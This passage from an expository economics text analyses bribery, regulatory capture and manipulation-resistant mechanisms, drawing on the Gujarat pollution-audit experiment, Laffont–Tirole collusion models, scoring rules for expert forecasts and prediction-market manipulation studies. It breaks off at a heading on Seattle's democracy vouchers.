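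Sugar shows why such opposition rarely forms without help. In 2018 the industry gave House incumbents about $5.2 million, while the three largest American sweet makers, which pay more for sugar because of the programme, together gave about $153,000. Many companies that use sugar had already moved production abroad or switched to corn syrup. When opponents do organise, their donations seem to affect votes. *Political Action Committee Contributions and U.S. Congressional Voting on Sugar Legislation* modelled donations from both sides and found that votes and donations influenced each other.

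Opposing an interest group does not guarantee its defeat, however. The 1985 amendment had the support of the Reagan administration, consumer groups and some businesses, but it lost by more than 120 votes. As in the menu auction, opposition may mainly make officials richer. Interest groups would also compete to control a public reserve.

### Whether choosing whom to bribe is hard

Computer scientists have asked whether the difficulty of planning a bribery campaign might protect a vote. This work is part of computational social choice, which studies how much computation it takes to run or manipulate a collective decision.

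When every member has one vote, a lobby that knows each member's price can buy the cheapest members until it has a majority. Planning is harder when parties or shareholders control blocs of different sizes. Suppose a lobby needs 51 of 100 votes. One bloc has 20 votes and costs 10, a second has 45 and costs 40, and a third has 35 and costs 33. If the lobby starts with the lowest price per vote, it buys the first two blocs for 50, but the first and third together have 55 votes and cost only 43.

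Tyutin and Zaporozhets point out that this is the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items for a bag to meet a minimum requirement at the lowest total price. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In 2007 Robin Christian, Michael Fellows, Frances Rosamond and Arkadii Slinko studied a related problem, in which a lobby wants to win several referendums at once by bribing as few voters as possible. They proved that this is very hard even when the lobby knows how everyone intends to vote, and concluded that such lobbying was virtually impossible.

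That conclusion is too strong, because results of this kind describe the worst case. They show that no fast method solves every instance, not that the instances a lobby faces are hard. The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. With 30 blocs and 435 votes, a standard method finds the cheapest majority in about 13,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Tyutin and Zaporozhets note that the problem would be simple if a lobby could buy part of a bloc, since it could then buy votes in order of price, starting with the bloc that charges least per vote.

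A lobby also does not need the cheapest plan. In the example, the simple method costs 50 instead of 43, or 16% too much, and a lobby that earned even $100 for every dollar it spent would hardly notice. Quick methods can also find good, if not the best, plans for the referendum problem. A much greater obstacle than calculating the cheapest plan is not knowing what members would accept, or whether one of them will go to the police.

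## Gujarat's pollution auditors: making inspectors costly to buy

A factory that wants a false inspection report has to win over one person rather than a majority, and it may well know what that person earns. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hardly needed to bribe inspectors because they hired them directly. In 2009, the state's pollution regulator and four economists tested a different system. Their experiment is one of the few tests of how much it costs to keep an inspector honest, a question economists have mostly studied in theory.

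### Auditors hired by the factories

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent the results to the board.

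The court's scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from keeping the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements, and the board reviewed their reports mostly as a formality.

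### The experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.

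In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To see how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants that were still using it. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as meeting the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

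The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms signing up. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because they discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished severe violations more often. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit,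 but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the published article found no clear fall in air pollution.

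Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from cleaner water and air. They call these figures tentative, and the costs leave out what plants spent on running their pollution equipment. Even if the benefits were 80% smaller, they would still roughly cover the estimated costs. The higher fee gave auditors 21,000 rupees more per audit, which was less than the estimated 26,000 rupees extra it cost them to take the measurements instead of skipping them.

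Because the plants received all the changes together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The changes also depend on one another, since a higher fee does not stop an auditor from taking bribes if nobody checks the readings, and re-checks do little if plants can still choose the most lenient auditor.

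### A reward as large as the bribe

In 1986, Jean Tirole analysed secret deals of this kind, which economists call collusion. In his model, a principal sets the rules for a firm, and an inspector who may find evidence about the firm can hide it for a bribe. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the model to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

Suppose a government buys a service from a firm, and an inspector may find proof that the firm's costs are 10 lower than it admits. The government would use the proof to cut the price by 10, so the firm's stake in hiding it is 10. Because bribery is illegal, the firm may have to pay through a middleman or a future job, and it spends 1.25 for each 1 the inspector gains. A bribe is therefore worth at most 10/1.25 = 8 to the inspector. If the government pays 8 for the proof, the firm cannot gain by offering more. The arrangement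 is then bribe-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by paying a participant to act differently. The government keeps 2 of the 10 it recovers. If the stake falls to 5, a reward of 4 is enough.

The government gains only because a bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the briber. If it were worth its full cost, the reward would have to be 10, and the inspection would save the government nothing. Laws that make bribes harder to hide therefore also reduce what the government must pay for honesty. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes some of the waste to inspectors' dislike of risk, and finds that the wasted share varies with the stake. If so, halving the stake will not always exactly halve the reward.

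Paying inspectors for proof of violations works only if they can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Gujarat's auditors could write down any number they liked, so a bonus for finding violations might have led them to accuse clean plants or demand money for not doing so. The experiment avoided this problem by paying auditors for reports that matched the re-checks.

By the model's standard, though, the accuracy pay looks too small. An auditor who dropped from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $5,250 over a full load of 15 audits. A factory threatened with losing its power supply would probably pay more than that. Auditors also feared being struck off, but another reason the reform worked may be that a factory and an auditor who had just met had no experience of making deals with each other. Bribery can take time to develop, and the experiment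 lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over time, for example if the staff who re-checked audits started colluding with auditors.

### Leaving firms less to gain

Because the reward has to match what firms stand to gain from hiding information, a government can save money by reducing that gain. Laffont and Tirole conclude that a government should do this when it fears capture. For a regulated firm, this means letting the firm keep less of any money it saves.

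Suppose the firm's managers can also cut costs by working harder. Full effort would save 10, and the managers value avoiding it at 5, so the net gain is 5. If the firm keeps a share *b* of whatever it saves, managers make a fraction *b* of the full effort. This saves 10*b*, the managers value avoiding it at 5*b*², and the economy loses 5(1 − *b*)² compared with full effort. A firm whose costs are naturally 10 lower than it admits also keeps only a share *b* of that advantage, so it gains 10*b* by hiding it, and the reward for proof is 8*b*.

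Suppose half of all firms have this hidden advantage, and inspectors find proof at half of those. In a quarter of cases the government pays the reward, and in another quarter the firm keeps its advantage undetected. These cost the government 2*b* + 2.5*b* = 4.5*b* on average.

| Share of savings the firm keeps | Firm's stake | Reward for proof | Average cost of rewards and hidden gains | Loss from weaker effort | Total cost |
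|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 6 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best share for the government is 55%. If inspectors were honest without a reward, only the hidden gains of 2.5*b* would matter, and the best share would be 75%. Because inspectors might be bribed, the government chooses weaker incentives, and firms cut their costs by 5.5 instead of 7.5. If the government paid every firm exactly its costs, firms would have nothing worth hiding, but managers would have no reason to save money.

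The same reasoning applies to consumers. Laffont and Tirole find that when consumer groups can influence a regulator, it may be better to make a firm charge one price for all its products, so that the groups gain nothing by arguing over which product should be cheaper. A related result is that an interest group has more influence when it benefits from keeping the government ignorant, because it can pay an inspector to hide what he found. Residents near a polluting factory want the government to know more, so they have no reason to pay an inspector to stay silent.

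Groups like these can still help by watching the regulator. In a separate paper with nearly the same title, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), Laffont and Tirole considered public hearings where advocacy groups can challenge a regulator who may side with the industry. They compared allowing the regulator to pay the firm from public funds with allowing it only to let the firm set prices that cover its average cost. Which works better depends on how much waste collusion causes and how well the advocacy groups do their job.

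### Splitting the evidence between agencies

Another approach is to divide oversight so that no single official knows everything a firm might want hidden. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models several self-interested regulators, each with part of the task and their own way of monitoring the firm.

Suppose a firm has two hidden advantages, and a bribe is worth only 80% of its amount to the officials who take it. Hiding both advantages is worth 10 to the firm. Hiding one is worth 6 if the other also stays hidden, but only 4 if the government learns about the other. A single regulator with proof of both could demand a bribe of 10, which is worth 8 to him, so the government must pay him 8 to reveal them. If two agencies each look for one advantage, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows whether its silence is worth 4 or 6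 to the firm. An agency that wants to be sure the firm will accept its offer can ask for no more than 4, which is worth 3.2 to its officials. The government can therefore pay 3.2 for each proof, or 6.4 for both, instead of 8.

The saving disappears if the agencies are willing to make offers the firm might refuse. An agency could ask for 6 and, if the firm refused, hand in the proof and collect its reward. To prevent this, the government would have to pay 4.8 for each proof, or 9.6 for both, which is more than it would pay a single regulator. Laffont and Martimort's result therefore holds only if regulators make offers that the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. That is plausible when a refused offer could end up in court. The agencies must also not share what they know, or they can act as one regulator again.

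Splitting a regulator also has a drawback. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that two regulators leave the firm with a smaller rent than one but regulate less efficiently. He argued that governments accept this loss because they have limited ability to commit to a policy.

Gujarat's re-checks were this kind of separation. The engineering colleges did not conduct the original audits of the plants in the experiment, so a factory that had bribed its auditor would also have had to bribe a college, without knowing whether the college would visit.

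### Pay that the briber cannot guess

A government can also keep an inspector's incentives secret. In *Making Corruption Harder* (2017), Ortner and Chassang showed that this can greatly reduce the cost of preventing bribery. Suppose a factory gains 1 by dumping waste and would lose 2 if punished. The inspector sees the dumping and can destroy the evidence in exchange for a bribe. If he does, the regulator may find out and dismiss him. His expected loss from taking the bribe, *y*, is the chance of discovery times his pay. With a 20% chance of discovery and pay of 5, for example, *y* is 1.

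If the factory knows *y*, it can offer the inspector slightly more than *y* and keep about 1 − *y*. Dumping stops being worthwhile only when *y* reaches 1, which requires pay of 5.

Now suppose *y* varies between inspectors and the factory knows only how it varies. Let F(*b*) be the share of inspectors who would accept a bribe of *b*, because they have less than *b* at risk. A factory that dumps and offers *b* gains 1, pays *b* if the inspector accepts, and suffers the punishment of 2 if he refuses. On average it gets

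1 − *b*F(*b*) − 2(1 − F(*b*)) = (2 − *b*)F(*b*) − 1.

Dumping does not pay if this is zero or less for every possible bribe, which means

F(*b*) ≤ 1/(2 − *b*).

The regulator wants inspectors to have as little at risk as possible, so it makes the two sides equal for every bribe from 0 to 1. Half of the inspectors then have nothing at risk, two thirds have no more than 0.5, and nobody has more than 1. The average is the area above the curve F:

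∫₀¹ (1 − 1/(2 − *b*)) d*b* = 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31.

With a 20% chance of discovery, average pay falls from 5 to about 1.5. The factory has no good bribe to offer. A token bribe fails half the time, so the factory faces an expected punishment of 1. A bribe of 0.5 succeeds two thirds of the time, and the bribe and the punishment together again cost 1 on average. A bribe of 1 always succeeds but uses up the whole gain.

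A simpler version puts 1 at risk for half of the inspectors and nothing for the rest, for an average of 0.5. New York City did something similar in Operation Ampscam, in which undercover police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. Contractors could not tell which inspectors were police, so every small bribe carried a risk.

### If the secret gets out

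The savings depend on factories not knowing how much their inspectors have at risk. A factory that learns the amount before deciding whether to dump will almost always dump, because nearly every inspector has less than 1 at risk. It gains 0.69 on average after paying the bribe. Under the two-level scheme, only half of the factories would dump if they knew the amount, because half of the inspectors still have 1 at risk.

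Leaks about an inspector's incentives matter less if they happen only after a factory has dumped its waste and is deciding what bribe to offer. The factory must then decide whether to dump knowing only the chance of a leak, and the regulator can compensate by putting more at risk. If there is a 10% chance that the factory will learn the inspector's incentives, the lowest average amount the regulator must put at risk rises from 0.31 to about 0.36. At 50% it is about 0.64, and if the factory always finds out, it returns to 1.

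An inspector with a lot at risk could show his payslip to justify a large bribe. Claims without proof do less harm, because an inspector with nothing at risk would make them too. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest paying all inspectors the same and varying how closely the regulator watches each one. Scrutiny does not appear on a payslip, and honest inspectors have no reason to resent it. In Gujarat, the board could re-check some auditors' work far more often than others' and tell only the auditors. The regulator also has to resist setting low pay or scrutiny for everyone, and a budget fixed in advance makes that easier.

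Secret incentives can also backfire if inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose 9% of inspectors would take a bribe that was 0.3 more than they had at risk, 25% would take one that was 0.5 more, and 49% would take one that was 0.7 more. If all have the same amount at risk, an offer 0.5 above it succeeds 25% of the time. If the regulator raises the amount by 0.2 for half of them and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the same offer succeeds 9% of the time with the first half and 49% with the second, or 29% on average. However, Ortner and Chassang prove that randomising helps when the best bribe under uniform pay is no more than half the punishment.

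A regulator rarely knows enough about its inspectors to check such conditions, but it can learn from their reports. If inspectors already have different amounts at risk, it can compare how often they report crimes. Shifting inspectors slightly towards the incentives that produce more reports, at the same total cost, will reduce crime. Comparing total reports before and after a large change is unreliable, because fewer reports may mean less crime or more bribery. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors under the new rules reported more pollution than those under the old ones, although their plants ended up polluting less.

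### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the new rules in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, did not approve them until 2015. According to J-PAL, software has since assigned auditors to plants at random, so neither the board's staff nor the auditors can choose which plants an auditor inspects. The plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019 the board had not introduced the on-site re-checks, and its officials were reviewing the auditors' reports themselves. 3ie suggests that the board lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors had resisted being checked.

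A plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it knows whom to approach once the software assigns one. Without re-checks, the auditor risks little by taking a bribe, so by the reasoning of Ortner and Chassang's model, a small one might be enough. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how well this partial version works.

In Surat, the board and some of the same researchers later tried a system that relies less on auditors. Sensors in factories send live readings of particle emissions, and plants trade permits to pollute. J-PAL reports that plants in this market cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with plants under the old rules. In the market, hiding one more unit of pollution saves a plant only the price of a permit, whereas a false audit could protect a very dirty plant from closure. Someone still has to make sure plants do not tamper with the sensors.

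Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's system but kept letting plants certify their own compliance. They had no private auditors to assign and no court order requiring any. In August 2025 India's central government issued national environmental audit rules that provide for the random assignment of certified auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The auditors will supplement the existing regulators. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could damage the auditors' credibility. Random assignment is the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy because software can do it at almost no cost, whereas re-checks need staff and money every year.

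## Paying expert advisers when someone has a stake in their advice

A regulator that doubts a pollution reading can have it retaken, but it cannot check a forecast that way because the event has not happened yet. Governments still base large decisions on forecasts, and the people who know most about a subject often have ties to someone who would profit from a particular answer.

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) uses the example of a city that must decide how much to spend on flood barriers. The city asks *n* experts how likely an extreme storm is within five years. In one version, it then spends $30 million plus $100 million times their average forecast, so an average of 40% means spending $70 million. A builder that earns 5% on the work would gain $1 million if the average rose from 40% to 60%. A climate scientist whose property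 would lose value next to a barrier would prefer a low average.

### What voting theory rules out

The city might first look for a way of combining opinions that nobody can manipulate. The best-known result is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. Suppose voters rank the options and a rule with no randomness picks one. Then at least one of these is true: one voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, the rule has at most two possible outcomes, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

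Suppose five councillors choose between a high barrier, a low one and none. The option with the most votes wins, and a tie means no barrier. Two councillors want a high barrier and two want none. The fifth likes the low barrier best and would rather have a high one than none. If she votes honestly for the low barrier, the other two options tie and the city gets no barrier, so she votes for the high one.

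The theorem shows only that such situations exist, and they may be rare. It does not cover a choice between two options, where a majority vote is safe, or cases where preferences follow a known pattern. For example, if the city is choosing the height of a barrier and everyone likes a height less the further it is from their ideal, it can safely choose the median ideal. A councillor who wants a higher barrier than the median changes nothing by exaggerating, and can only lower the result by understating her ideal.

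Voting rules that use chance can prevent manipulation, but only in limited forms. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every manipulation-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simple rules in which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two options can win. For example, the city could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, but Gibbard considered such schemes unattractive.

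### Bribes between participants

When the government can pay or charge people, many more rules give them a reason to report truthfully. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. But payments also create opportunities for side deals. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2018) gives the example of two bidders who value an item at 10 and 9. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 9. If she instead gives the second bidder 4 to bid only 1, the price falls to 1 and each bidder is better off by 4.

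Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, called a rule bribe-proof if nobody gains by misreporting alone and no participant can pay one other participant to misreport so that both gain. He assumed that people value outcomes in money and that any possible valuation can change gradually into any other. He also assumed that, for every valuation and every outcome, another possible valuation favours that outcome more strongly over all the rest. Under these assumptions, if the number of outcomes is finite or valuations can change smoothly enough, a bribe-proof rule must produce the same outcome and the same payments whatever anybody reports.

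The reason is that under any rule that responds to reports, a small change in someone's report can sometimes change the outcome. Suppose one resident's report decides between a high barrier and a low one. Because valuations change gradually, at some valuation he is indifferent between the two, and near that point he would change his report for a dollar. Anyone who gains more than a dollar from the change will pay him. Schummer's result therefore holds even if most of every bribe is lost before it reaches the recipient, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's model such losses make it cheaper to keep inspectors honest. Mizukami (2003) later reached the same conclusion as Schummer from weaker assumptions in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*.

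The exceptions are narrow. The median rule is bribe-proof if any height is possible and everybody loses the same amount for each metre the barrier is from their ideal height. If the barrier moves by a metre, the median resident then loses exactly as much as any briber can gain. If some people care more per metre than others, a briber can profit. Mihalák and colleagues found bribe-proof rules for buying from suppliers whose costs can take only two known values. In some of these problems, such as buying a route through a network, bribe-proof rules become impossible if there is a third possible cost.

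Schummer described his theorem as a worst case, in which the two people trust each other and know each other's valuations. He pointed to work by Jacques Crémer, who found rules that pairs of participants cannot exploit if they do not know each other's valuations, although groups of three still can. But *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* found that very simple bribes can work in second-price auctions even when bidders do not know each other's valuations.

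### Paying for accuracy

The city has an advantage over the auctioneer, because it will eventually see whether the storm came. It can use a scoring rule, a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome and is highest on average for an honest forecast. If β is the city's total budget for paying experts, Wüthrich and colleagues' rule for this example pays an expert who forecasts *r*

(β/3n) · (o·r − r²/2 + 1),

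where *o* is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it does not. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who forecasts 90% gets about $125,000 if the storm comes and $50,000 if it does not. Reporting a probability that differs by *d* from what she believes costs her (β/3n) · d²/2 on average.

Now suppose she also gains *c* for every dollar the city spends, perhaps because she owns shares in the builder. Let ℓ be the decision's sensitivity to forecasts, which is $100 million here. Raising her forecast by *d* adds ℓd/n to spending, which is worth cℓd/n to her. She therefore exaggerates until the last bit of exaggeration costs as much as it earns, at

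d = 3cℓ/β.

If *c* is a quarter of a cent, the first percentage point of exaggeration earns her $125 and costs her $4. She stops at 15 points. If all 20 experts have the same interest, the city spends $15 million too much. For any sum γ of the experts' outside interests, the excess spending in this example is 3(γ/β)(ℓ²/n).

A larger budget reduces the exaggeration but never ends it, because a small lie costs almost nothing while its benefit is proportional to its size. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no other payment or decision rule avoids this. Whatever rules the city adopts, there are beliefs for which its spending differs from what honest forecasts would produce by at least about

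(γ/β)(ℓ²/n).

This expression leaves out constants and a factor that grows slowly with *n*, which together make a large difference. With the numbers above, the proven minimum distortion is only about $60,000, while the paper's mechanism guarantees only that distortion will not exceed $30 million. The formula is a better guide to how manipulation changes than to how large it is. Doubling the budget halves manipulation, and doubling the decision's sensitivity quadruples it. Doubling the number of experts halves it only if the new experts have no stake in the decision, since otherwise γ doubles too.

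Decisions that depend on a threshold are especially vulnerable to manipulation. If the city builds a $100 million barrier when the average forecast reaches 50% and nothing otherwise, a tiny lie can change the decision. In this case, the distortion has been proven to be at least a sixteenth of the jump in spending, or $6.25 million, however much the city pays its experts.

Wüthrich and colleagues call their general design the adaptive-payment mechanism. It follows the city's preferred decision rule and penalizes inaccuracy most where forecasts most affect the decision. Suppose the city treats every forecast below 40% as 40% and every forecast above 60% as 60%. An ordinary scoring rule would spend much of its budget encouraging accuracy in ranges where it doesn't affect the decision. Compared with that rule, the adaptive mechanism triples the penalty for a small lie between 40% and 60% and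 halves it elsewhere, at the same total cost. An expert with a given outside interest then exaggerates a third as much between 40% and 60%. The formula for the flood barrier is the special case in which spending changes at the same rate across all forecasts.

### Keeping the builder out

The city can do better if the experts have no stake of their own and the builder has to bribe them. In the model, the builder offers each expert a share of whatever the city spends, and *v* is the builder's profit per dollar of that spending. Wüthrich and colleagues show that bribery stops completely when β/v exceeds about ℓ²/n, again leaving out constants. They also prove that if the budget is too small, every mechanism fails for some beliefs. In the flood example, where *v* is 5 cents, a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough to stop bribery.

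The builder gives up on bribing the experts because it would have to pay the promised share on all the city's spending, including money the city would have spent anyway. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, promising them a total of 0.1 cents per dollar would raise spending by about $300,000 and the builder's profit by $15,000. But the city never spends less than $30 million, so the promise would cost at least $30,000. A larger bribe would raise the cost at least as fast as the profit.

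| Experts | Sufficient budget | Average reward for correcting a 30-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | $60,000 |
| 20 | $5 million | $3,750 |
| 50 | $2 million | $600 |
| 100 | $1 million | $150 |

Going from 5 experts to 50 cuts the required budget tenfold. Each expert then controls a tenth as much of the decision, but the builder still has to offer her a share of the whole to influence her as strongly as before. But the smaller budget also has to cover ten times as many people, so each expert's reward for accuracy falls a hundredfold, as the table's last column shows. An expert who needs a month of modelling to correct a 30-point error will not do it for $600. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the effort of making a good forecast and the cost of recruiting experts.

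The result also depends on the builder offering experts a share of spending. Suppose it can pay for a particular forecast instead. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who believes 40% but reports 90% loses about $10,400 on average. Her report adds $2.5 million to spending and $125,000 to the builder's profit, so the builder can easily compensate her. Hiring more experts on the same budget does not help, because her loss and the builder's gain shrink together. Keeping individual forecasts secret would not stop the builder from checking what it has bought, because the expert's eventual payment would reveal her forecast. She could prove it by showing her payslip, much as an inspector could in Ortner and Chassang's model.

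Collusion also undoes the benefit of hiring many experts. If 20 experts each hold shares in the builder, every exaggeration benefits all of them, but an expert acting alone considers only her own gain. If they agree to exaggerate together, each considers all 20 gains and exaggerates up to 20 times as much. The city is then no better protected than if it had paid its whole budget to a single expert who held all their shares.

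Finally, the city needs an outcome that it can observe and that the experts cannot change. A storm within five years meets both conditions, although the experts must wait for their money. The sea level in 2100 does not, because the city cannot observe it in time to pay the experts. Some outcomes can be observed only if a particular decision is made. For example, a company that cancels a product never learns whether it would have sold. Experts can also influence some outcomes. An employee who is paid for accurate forecasts and has predicted that a project will finish late may have a reason to delay it.

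### Village lenders in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation based on real loans. In 2021 they had worked with Makerere University in Uganda to lend about $80 each to 79 farmers in four villages, after asking other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay. Eighty-five percent repaid in full. The lending study did not use the adaptive-payment mechanism, but it provided realistic figures for repayment and for how much villagers' opinions differ.

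The simulated lender earns 20% on a loan that the borrower repays and loses the whole amount otherwise. Lending the maximum to everyone earns 2 cents per dollar. The profit rises to 3.75 cents if the lender sets the size of each loan by the average forecast of 500 advisers and pays them enough to deter a briber who gains 10% of the loan. With ten advisers, the same rule earns 1.86 cents, slightly less than lending the maximum to everyone, but a rule less sensitive to the forecast earns more than lending the maximum to everyone.

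The simulation assumes that advisers are honest once the budget reaches the level the theory requires, so it tests whether honest advice is worth its price but not whether the payments would keep real villagers honest. The case with 500 advisers is also hard to imagine in practice, because the required budget on an $80 loan is less than a dollar, which leaves each adviser a fraction of a cent.

### Prices as forecasts

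A city could also take its probability from a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens. The share price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Traders who think a builder has pushed the price too high can profit by betting against it, which ought to bring the price back down.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long manipulated prices last on Manifold, a site where people then traded in a currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have the price raised by five points, lowered by five points or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone only 44% of the change in two months. Moving a price cost at most about $2.

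If the city's spending followed such a price, a five-point push would add $5 million to the barrier budget and $250,000 to the builder's profit. But Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately left out markets that were expensive to move, and the remaining ones had only 27 traders on average. Prices in markets with more traders recovered by 33% in the first week, compared with 17% in the rest. A follow-up with 110 markets that used money convertible into dollars gave broadly similar results over six days. Much larger exchanges would cost more to push, and the experiment does not show how quickly their prices would recover.

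Colin Camerer's racetrack experiment in the 1990s had a different result. He placed large random bets on horses and cancelled them minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers broadly agree about what the odds should be because races happen again and again. In their model, prices recover slowly when traders treat the price itself as evidence. Consistent with this, they found that markets on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus recovered by 47% in a week, compared with 23% for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. An independent forecast may therefore protect a market from manipulation as well as inform the city.

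### What lobbyists know

People with a stake in a decision often know more about it than the government does, so a government that refuses to listen to them will make mistakes. This is the best argument for tolerating lobbying, and it holds even if every lobbyist is selfish. The flood-barrier model leaves out this benefit because it treats outside interests only as a source of error.

A government can learn from how much lobbying takes place. *How To Avoid Awarding a Valuable Asset* (Bucovetsky and Glazer, 2006) considers a government that wants to hand over an asset, such as a public facility, only if it is not too valuable to private owners. Two firms know the value, and each decides whether to pay a fixed cost to lobby. The government keeps the asset if both lobby. If lobbying costs 20, each firm lobbies with a probability of 60% when the asset is worth 100 and 90% when it is worth 400,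 so both lobby 36% of the time in the first case and 81% in the second. A government that initially thought the two values equally likely should put the chance of the higher one at 69% after both firms lobby. Tullock's view that lobbying is pure waste leaves out the benefit of this information.

Martimort and Semenov (2004), in *Communication by Interest Groups and the Organization of Lobbying*, work out how a government should use an interest group's advice when it cannot check that advice and does not pay for it. Suppose the policy is the strictness of a building standard. The industry knows which strictness θ suits it, while the government knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The government wants θ + δ because it also cares about everyone else, so δ measures the conflict between the two. If the government promised to add δ to whatever the industry reported,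 the industry would lower its report by δ.

If the government can commit to a rule in advance, its best rule is to set a minimum standard and let the industry choose anything at or above it. In this example the minimum is 2δ.

| Conflict δ | Minimum standard | How often the industry gets its ideal | Government's loss compared with never listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
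| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The loss is the average squared distance between the policy and what a fully informed government would choose. When the conflict is mild, ignoring the industry's advice makes this loss about ten times as large. When the conflict, δ, reaches 0.5, the advice is worthless, and the government should ignore it and set a fixed standard. A government that wants to limit lobbying should therefore begin with the groups whose aims differ most from the public's.

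Martimort and Semenov use the same model to study whether groups should lobby together. They find that a government does better with a single coalition when the conflict is small, because the average of several groups' wishes is easier to predict than any one group's. When the conflict is larger, the government does better hearing the groups separately, because a coalition reports only the average, not how far apart its members are.

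The minimum works only if the government keeps its promise. Once the industry has chosen a standard of 0.6, the government knows that θ is 0.6 and would like to raise the standard by δ. If the industry expects that, it will stop choosing honestly. The government also has to know δ, and lobbyists may first try to persuade it that the conflict is smaller than it is. People without a lobby report nothing under this rule, and their interests count only through the government's own estimate of δ.

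## Seattle's vouchers and quadratic funding: public money that follows many small supporters

People without a lobby can still support sympathetic candidates, but a voter who gives $25 pays all of it and gets almost none of the benefit, as happens in any large group. Governments can remove most of that cost by distributing public money according to the choices of many small supporters. Seattle gives residents vouchers to donate to candidates, and quadratic funding matches small donations far more generously than large ones.

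### How the vouchers work

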